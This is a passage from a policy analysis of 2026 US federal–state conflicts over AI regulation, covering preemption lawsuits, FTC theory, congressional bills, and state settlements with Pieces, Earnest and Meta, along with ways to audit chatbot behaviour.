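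The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Justice Department (2026)). It did not rely on the Commerce Clause or on a conflict with federal rules, the two grounds Trump had specifically suggested. The law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking tool rejects more people of one race or sex. It also exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department said the requirement forced companies to take race and sex into account, and the exemption permitted some kinds of discrimination.

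A win on this argument would have threatened similar anti-discrimination laws, but not SB 53, the companion-chatbot laws or ordinary consumer-protection suits. The choice suggests that the department's lawyers had little confidence in the Commerce Clause argument after *Ross*, at least for a first case.

No judge ruled on it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the department, xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the schedule, and that a magistrate judge barred enforcement until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May Polis signed a narrower law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires disclosure and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions,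 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The lawsuit gave Colorado's legislators another reason to act, but it probably wasn't the main one. They had already postponed the law once, businesses had been lobbying against it for two years, and the governor had never much liked it. Still, Trump got most of what he wanted in Colorado without winning in court.

The department was more cautious in Minnesota. On 18 August it responded to xAI's challenge to the nudification ban with a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on xAI's request for an injunction. The department argued that the state law was broader than federal law, which requires knowledge and makes an exception for matters of public concern.

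The criticism of Minnesota's drafting is fair, but a state law can go further than a federal one without conflicting with it. xAI could obey both by switching the feature off in Minnesota, as it had already done. The filing also shows that Trump's promise to leave child-safety laws alone was narrower than it sounded. It limited only what his advisers could propose to Congress, so his lawyers could still criticise a law passed partly to stop sexual images of children. Minnesota's legislators approved the law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

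### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC's draft statement is a more inventive attempt to override state law. FTC (2026) argues that users expect objective, accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits. If a state forces a company to distort answers in this way, the company can't obey both governments, and the state law is "impliedly preempted". Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the draft for comment.

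In 2025, Missouri's attorney general accused AI companies of misleading customers with a ranking of presidents. The FTC makes a similar argument about deception, but extends it from companies' own choices to changes that a state requires.

The weakest step is the claim that a company can't obey both governments. The FTC objects to undisclosed distortion, so a company could comply with the state law and tell users it is doing so. In their comment, the 21 attorneys general also dispute the assumption that a model has a neutral answer for the state to distort. Developers shape answers through their choice of training data and post-training, and they already block instructions for weapons of mass destruction. A customer who buys hiring software presumably expects it not to break discrimination law.

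The attorneys general also noted that the FTC concedes its governing statute does not expressly override state law, and that the agency's main example was the Colorado law that had been replaced seven weeks earlier. All 21 attorneys general were Democrats, unlike the bipartisan group that had fought the moratorium. The split is understandable, because many Republican attorneys general oppose the anti-discrimination rules that the FTC was attacking but still want to sue chatbot companies over child safety.

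EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the FTC would judge which AI answers were accurate enough, which it said would violate the First Amendment. It also warned that such a vague standard would invite improper pressure on developers. A company that did not know which answers the FTC considered ideological might make its chatbot kinder to the president to be safe.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement by early December. Even a final statement would mainly explain to companies how the agency reads the law. A chatbot maker could cite it in state court, where the judge might or might not find it persuasive. Florida's case against OpenAI will probably test some version of this defence sooner, because the federal judge who sent the case back to state court left ordinary preemption arguments open.

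### Did the pressure make states hold back?

States kept passing AI laws in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new ones by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. But the number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29.

If the threat to broadband money had worked, states with the most to lose should have been the most cautious about passing AI laws, but there is little sign that they were. States that had passed an AI law that year stood to receive an average of $742 million from the programme, compared with $921 million for those that had not, but nearly all of that difference came from California. It had not yet passed an AI law that year but was expected to, and counting it among the states with new laws reverses the result, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for those without. Party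 control also explains little, since 61% of fully Republican state governments and 69% of fully Democratic ones had passed a law.

The subjects changed more than the number did. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control, while broad rules on algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Trump's order may have influenced this shift, since he had exempted child safety from his proposal to Congress and attacked Colorado's discrimination law. The previous year's many news reports about teenagers harmed by chatbots may also have influenced it. Brennen thinks the two subjects Trump exempted, child safety and data centres, would have attracted attention anyway, and that seems right.

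### Bills that would replace state law

Congress can override state AI laws, which Trump could not do, and by September 2026 its members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). For state officials, the wording of a preemption clause matters more than whether a bill has one. A clause covering "laws regulating AI models" could block SB 53 but not a lawsuit over false advertising, while a clause covering any state action "relating to" AI could block both.

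The most prominent bipartisan proposal came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

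This wording would probably suspend SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It should leave most of the lawsuits against OpenAI intact, because statutes against deceptive advertising apply to products of every kind. California's nuisance suit is a harder case. It also relies on a general statute, but Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and the company could argue that such an order targets development.

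The draft is much better than the 2025 moratorium because it offers federal duties in exchange for the state laws it suspends. Its three-year limit also forces Congress to revisit the question. But three years is a long time in this industry, since ChatGPT was only three years old when Trump signed his order.

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published in October after obtaining a confidential copy. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

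Defendants benefit when a federal clause overriding state law is ambiguous. A company facing nine state lawsuits would cite the clause in all nine, and the states could spend years arguing about what Congress meant before any judge considered what the chatbot had done. Congress could avoid this by listing the kinds of state law it wants to override and stating that general consumer-protection, nuisance and criminal laws still apply.

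### What the Accord and the midterms changed

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

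Because the Accord is not a federal law, it does not override state law. It may help the states, because an attorney general can call a company deceptive if it advertises that independent auditors check its safety and then gives them nothing useful to look at. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to chatbot makers in December 2025 asking for outside audits and got no public commitment. Trump got a promise of auditors within months, but state officials have no right to see what the auditors find.

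Because of the Accord, companies can now argue in Congress that federal supervision already exists and that state rules duplicate it. That argument will be weak until the auditors have published something or forced a company to change its plans.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms made a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them much less likely. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as an opening for light-touch federal rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could come.

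A federal deal would have to impose real duties on developers to satisfy Democrats and give Trump some relief from state laws. If the two sides can't agree, states keep their existing laws and powers, so attorneys general who like their current powers can wait. Companies have more reason to want a deal soon, because more state laws take effect in January.

### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a national rule is that a frontier model is a national product. People in Texas use a model shaped partly by California's legislature, which they can't vote for. A cyberattack by a runaway agent can hit any state, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies needed to judge some of the risks. The federal government had already delayed some models, as Massachusetts noted, because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and no state could easily have made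 that decision.

Trump's order also stresses the burden on start-ups. This argument is stronger against laws on hiring or lending software than against the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on large companies.

States reply that Congress has had years to write a national rule and hasn't done so. If it had passed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would have removed many state protections without replacing them. The states can also cite the companion-chatbot laws as evidence that experiments work. California and New York went first, and most of the fourteen states that followed in 2026 built on their laws by requiring warnings and addressing self-harm. They differed mainly on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican bills tended to be stricter. Companies can cope with that much variety, and legislators elsewhere can see which version works before copying it.

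The case for a national rule is strongest for testing frontier models and reporting dangerous incidents, because one federal office with full reports is better than three state offices with partial ones. The case is much weaker for consumer protection, where state officials have policed false advertising alongside the FTC for decades and companies have still sold cars and medicines nationwide. A sensible federal law would therefore replace state frontier rules only where it set equivalent duties, and would let state attorneys general enforce those duties when federal officials did not.

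### Where the two levels already work together

Congress could let state attorneys general enforce federal chatbot rules, as it did with the children's privacy law, COPPA. Under COPPA, the FTC writes the rules and a state attorney general can sue in federal court to enforce them. A company then faces one set of rules but more than fifty possible enforcers, so it can't escape the rules by persuading a single agency not to enforce them.

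Federal and state laws on intimate images cover different stages of the same harm. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms have 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, and the FTC can act if they fail. States such as Minnesota and cities such as San Francisco target the tools that make the images, which the federal removal rule doesn't cover. Victims need both, because people have already seen an image by the time it is removed, and a ban on tools doesn't remove images already online.

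Federal and state officials also bring cases together. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states jointly sued Ticketmaster over its ticket sales. A similar suit against a chatbot maker would combine the FTC's national reach with state penalties. The company would also have little basis for objecting to a patchwork of state enforcement, since the FTC and the states would be making the same claims in one complaint.

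The Justice Department may also become a partner to the states. In November 2026 it created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). State prosecutors who find AI-generated sexual images of children often need federal help to trace a suspect in another state or country, and they could be asking the department for that help while it criticises their state's AI law in court.

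## Do settlements bind, and can state offices check compliance?

State settlements bind the companies that sign them, but they differ in who checks compliance. In an August 2026 settlement, Meta accepted an outside auditor with access to its raw data. Two smaller settlements over AI products, one with Texas in 2024 and one with Massachusetts in 2025, leave most of the checking to the company. None of the three sets a standard for a chatbot's answers, and most state offices would probably struggle to test a chatbot on their own.

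### Two small AI settlements

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, and in a patient's record it could lead to the wrong treatment. Healthcare Dive reported that Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". In September 2024 Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance.

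For five years, Pieces must either disclose what its error rates mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to assess its products. It paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the agreement covered only how it reported errors, not whether its products were safe. It also said it could ask to end the agreement after one year, according to Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal.

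Anyone can check whether Pieces explains its error rate by reading its advertisements. Checking the rate itself is much harder. If the true rate is *p* per summary, the chance that *n* summaries in a row contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To push that chance down to 5%, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

summaries. For a rate of one in 100,000, that means 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. At ten minutes each, one full-time reviewer would need about 25 years. The most useful thing Pieces could disclose is therefore how many summaries it reviewed, because a few thousand clean ones can't support such a claim.

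Massachusetts got more from Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that uses AI models to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The state attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest failed to test its models for discrimination. One model marked applicants down if former students of their college often defaulted, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It had stopped using that measure nearly eight years earlier.

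Earnest must now test its lending models for bias every year and decide which events, such as a model update, call for an extra test. It must keep an inventory that records how it trained each model, when it used the model and how the model performed in tests. It must also document every automated lending decision and keep the records for four years. An internal team oversees the testing, and the company must report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

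The agreement sets no numerical pass mark, and Earnest has considerable discretion over when to run extra tests. But with these records an investigator could determine which model rejected a particular applicant, what information it used and whether the company had tested it.

### What Meta agreed to

Nearly every attorney general had worked on an investigation of social media companies since 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. A large group of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep teenagers hooked and had misled families about the risks. Meta settled in August 2026, about a week after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment.

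The 51 participating states and territories will get between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which added up the payment schedules. Meta put the total at about $18 billion. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) explains that the difference is mostly a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas.

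These are enormous sums for the states, but Meta can afford them. Its advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it earns each year's guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion in less than two days. The changes to its apps may cost it more, because they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

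- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- no notifications at night or during school hours;
- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- age checks to find users under 18 and remove those under 13.

Videos of 22 minutes or longer and messages don't count towards the two hours. Some terms are unusually precise. For example, any commercially available age check Meta uses may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. It is too early to say whether the terms work, because Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce many of the changes and until August to meet the first accuracy targets.

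An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can examine internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval within 90 days. The two sides had until 26 October to choose an auditor, but had apparently not announced a choice by early December.

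The states must keep the full audit reports confidential, and the public will get only a summary of each. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, complains that this leaves parents unable to judge the data for themselves. The auditor leaves after the fifth annual report, but most of Meta's duties last ten years, so the states will have to do much more of the checking themselves in the second half of the agreement.

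Meta also promised not to mislead people about its safety features, but this term is weak. The auditor doesn't check compliance with it, and a state can enforce it only if most of the six-office committee agrees and Meta has had 30 days' notice.

### Terms that depend on rivals

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the states' money also depends on those companies accepting the duties and on the most profitable of them making comparable payments. If a state gives any of the three easier terms than Meta's, it may have to loosen Meta's terms to match.

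Meta defends this arrangement in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by saying that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. That is a fair point, but the states now have a direct financial reason to press Meta's competitors into accepting rules that Meta negotiated. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists criticisms of the deal, including "regulatory capture via litigation" and the objection that some of the changes would be unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them.

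Child-safety groups mostly think the settlement requires too little of Meta. It does not restrict infinite scroll, and it relies heavily on parents to supervise their children. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries instead that age checks will invade the privacy of adults too, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that the settlement's terms were still steps in the right direction that "weren't there yesterday". He seems right about the time limits and the auditor, which Meta had not adopted despite several years of public criticism.

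### Where the $942 million came from

New Mexico declined to join the other states against Meta and took the company to trial alone. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. In October Newsroom America described the states suing OpenAI as following a strategy that had won $942 million from Meta, but that money comes from New Mexico's case and is not part of the multistate settlement.

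New Mexico's judgment against Meta was not yet final. Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reported that Meta had said it would appeal and had asked to post a bond to stop the state from collecting in the meantime. New Mexico says that if the judgment survives, the state will get more than eight times as much per resident as it would have got from the multistate deal.

| | Legal form | Money | Who checks | How long |
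| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces, 2024 | Assurance of voluntary compliance | None | An outside auditor, but only if Pieces prefers that to disclosure | Five years |
| Earnest, 2025 | Assurance of discontinuance | $2.5 million | An internal team; the company reports on its compliance | Yearly tests; four years of lending records |
| Meta and 51 attorneys general, 2026 | Consent judgment | $12.2–17.2 billion | An independent auditor | Five annual audits; most duties last ten years |
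| Meta and New Mexico, 2026 | Judgment after trial | $942 million | Meta reports to the court and the state twice a year | Five years, with a possible pause during the appeal |

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to stop under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations involving a minor. The multistate settlement contains no such ban, although many of the same attorneys general had written to Meta about such conversations in 2025.

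But Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor or to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms. He called the state's proposals on algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026), and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The settling states got an auditor and an optional feed without personalised recommendations because Meta agreed to both. Whistleblowers and others regarded the auditor as a key part of the settlement (Swift, *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, 2026).

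New Mexico may benefit from the settlement anyway. One of the state's lawyers told legislators that Meta would find it hard to leave a single state out of changes it was making nearly everywhere else.

### Which terms would suit a chatbot

Some of Meta's terms could go into a settlement with OpenAI almost unchanged. ChatGPT could have a time limit, a night block and parental alerts for teenagers, and the states could set the same kind of accuracy target for its age checks. An ordinary chatbot has no real counterpart to like counts or beauty filters.

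Compliance is harder to check for the content of a chatbot's answers than for a night block. A night block is ordinary software that works the same way until an engineer changes it. A ban on sexual role-play with minors depends on a model or filter recognising the role-play, and an update meant to improve the chatbot's fiction could make that recognition less reliable. A company could therefore break its promise unintentionally while the ban remains in its policy.

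A useful agreement would therefore limit how often the chatbot fails a defined test, and require a new test whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Earnest's small agreement is a better starting point than Meta's, because it already links tests to model updates and requires a record of each version. But Earnest's models produce a decision and a price, which a tester can compare across groups of applicants, whereas somebody has to read and judge a chatbot's replies.

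New Mexico's experience also suggests that states should request measurable limits. An order that ChatGPT may endorse a user's delusion in no more than, say, one of every 1,000 test conversations would be much easier to enforce than an order to make it "less sycophantic", which would invite Biedscheid's objection. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, notes that many of Biedscheid's terms are more rigid than the flexible duties in proposed federal law. Rigid terms have costs, but they make a breach easier to prove.

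A clause that depends on rivals might also appeal to OpenAI, which objects to being singled out. But the strictest protections would then have to wait for the least willing competitor. States could avoid this by making the basic duties unconditional, as they did with Meta, and making only the extra restrictions depend on rivals.

### How to check a promise about behaviour

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will not encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. To check this, testers would first write a varied set of conversations and agree on what counts as encouragement. They would then run the conversations on the public product, using accounts that appear to belong to teenagers. Some conversations would have to be long, because chatbots can go wrong gradually. A single-question test would have missed what happened to Allan Brooks over several weeks of talking to ChatGPT.

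The formula for Pieces gives the number of conversations needed. If the chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 300 has a 26% chance of catching a failure, while a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, reading 3,000 conversations takes one person about three months. Another AI model can sort the conversations first, but people still have to check a sample of its judgments.

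The testers would then have to repeat the work after every significant update. Even so, a rise from three failures in 3,000 to nine could easily be chance. Outside tests aren't enough for rare but serious failures, so an auditor also needs the company's records of real conversations. Once names had been removed, the auditor could read a random sample and every conversation the company's filters had flagged. This intrudes on users' privacy, so the agreement should limit who sees the conversations and for how long.

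The company would also have to keep a dated list of versions and let the auditor use the old ones. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a bad answer came from a new model, a changed instruction or chance. The auditor should keep some of the test conversations secret, because a company that has seen them all can train its model to pass.

As far as is publicly known, no agreement gives a state this kind of access to a frontier developer's chatbot. OpenAI's restructuring terms give California regular meetings with executives but no right to incident records. San Francisco's injunction against Briver is far easier to enforce because it bans a whole kind of website, and an investigator can find a breach with just a browser.

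### Do states have the people?

State offices seldom publish how many engineers or data scientists they employ, but the Meta case gives some idea of what a large investigation costs. Meta is paying $75 million towards the states' investigation and litigation costs, including grants from the National Association of Attorneys General. Divided evenly, that is about $1.5 million for each of the 51 jurisdictions, for work that began in 2021. The real cost may have been higher, but working together let small states join a case that few of them could have brought alone.

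Joint work is slow, however. The states took nearly five years to go from opening their investigation to trial, and an AI company may replace its main model many times in that period. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement put AI developers on notice that they would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy". The pace of the October lawsuits against OpenAI suggests she is right that states will sue quickly, though they may not win as soon as she implies.

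Private law firms fill some of the gap, as they do in Baltimore's suit against xAI and Kentucky's against Character Technologies. Such firms often work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. Defenders say this lets a state sue a rich company without risking taxpayers' money, and they have a point, since the alternative may be no case at all. But this fee gives the firm little reason to push for better settlement terms on the product itself, and the firm's work usually ends when the company pays. States could reduce the problem by setting aside part of each settlement for years of testing.

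In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah tried another way to get expertise by forming an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies' engineers can explain things that a state lawyer would take months to learn. But the task force can't order either company to do anything, and it relies on advice from companies that its members may have to investigate. It would be most useful if it produced a public set of tests that any state could run, while independent researchers wrote a separate set that was kept secret. California chose to build its own expertise and was setting up an AI oversight unit by February 2026.

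### Elections, parties and donations

An elected attorney general gets most of the publicity on the day a company settles. Few voters will notice whether the same office reads an audit report four years later, and somebody else may hold the job by then. The Meta agreement lasts ten years, which will span at least two elections in most states. A committee of several offices makes continued monitoring more likely, because they are unlikely to all lose interest at once. The agreement requires the committee to be bipartisan.

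Party politics seems to influence who gets sued. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, as does Florida, which sued first. Virginia and Oregon, which sued xAI over Grok, have Democratic ones. But Arizona, the eighth state in the October group, also has a Democratic attorney general, as does California, which sued OpenAI separately in November over the Hugging Face break-in. The joint investigation of OpenAI involves forty-two states, and attorneys general of both parties signed the letter to xAI. A partisan motive doesn't make a claim false, but it lets a company argue that the state is punishing it for its politics. That argument is harder to believe when officials from both parties act together.

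Companies also lobby attorneys general directly, and they can donate to the Republican and Democratic associations that help attorneys general win elections. Law firms can donate too, including firms that want to represent a state. These donations are legal and don't prove that an attorney general did anyone a favour. The Meta case suggests that donations can't buy general immunity, since one of the richest companies in the country ended up facing nearly every attorney general. Influence would be harder to spot in the years after a settlement, when an office can decide not to pursue a breach. The public summaries of Meta's audits should make it harder to let a breach pass unnoticed, because anyone will be able to see what the auditor found and ask what the states did about it.
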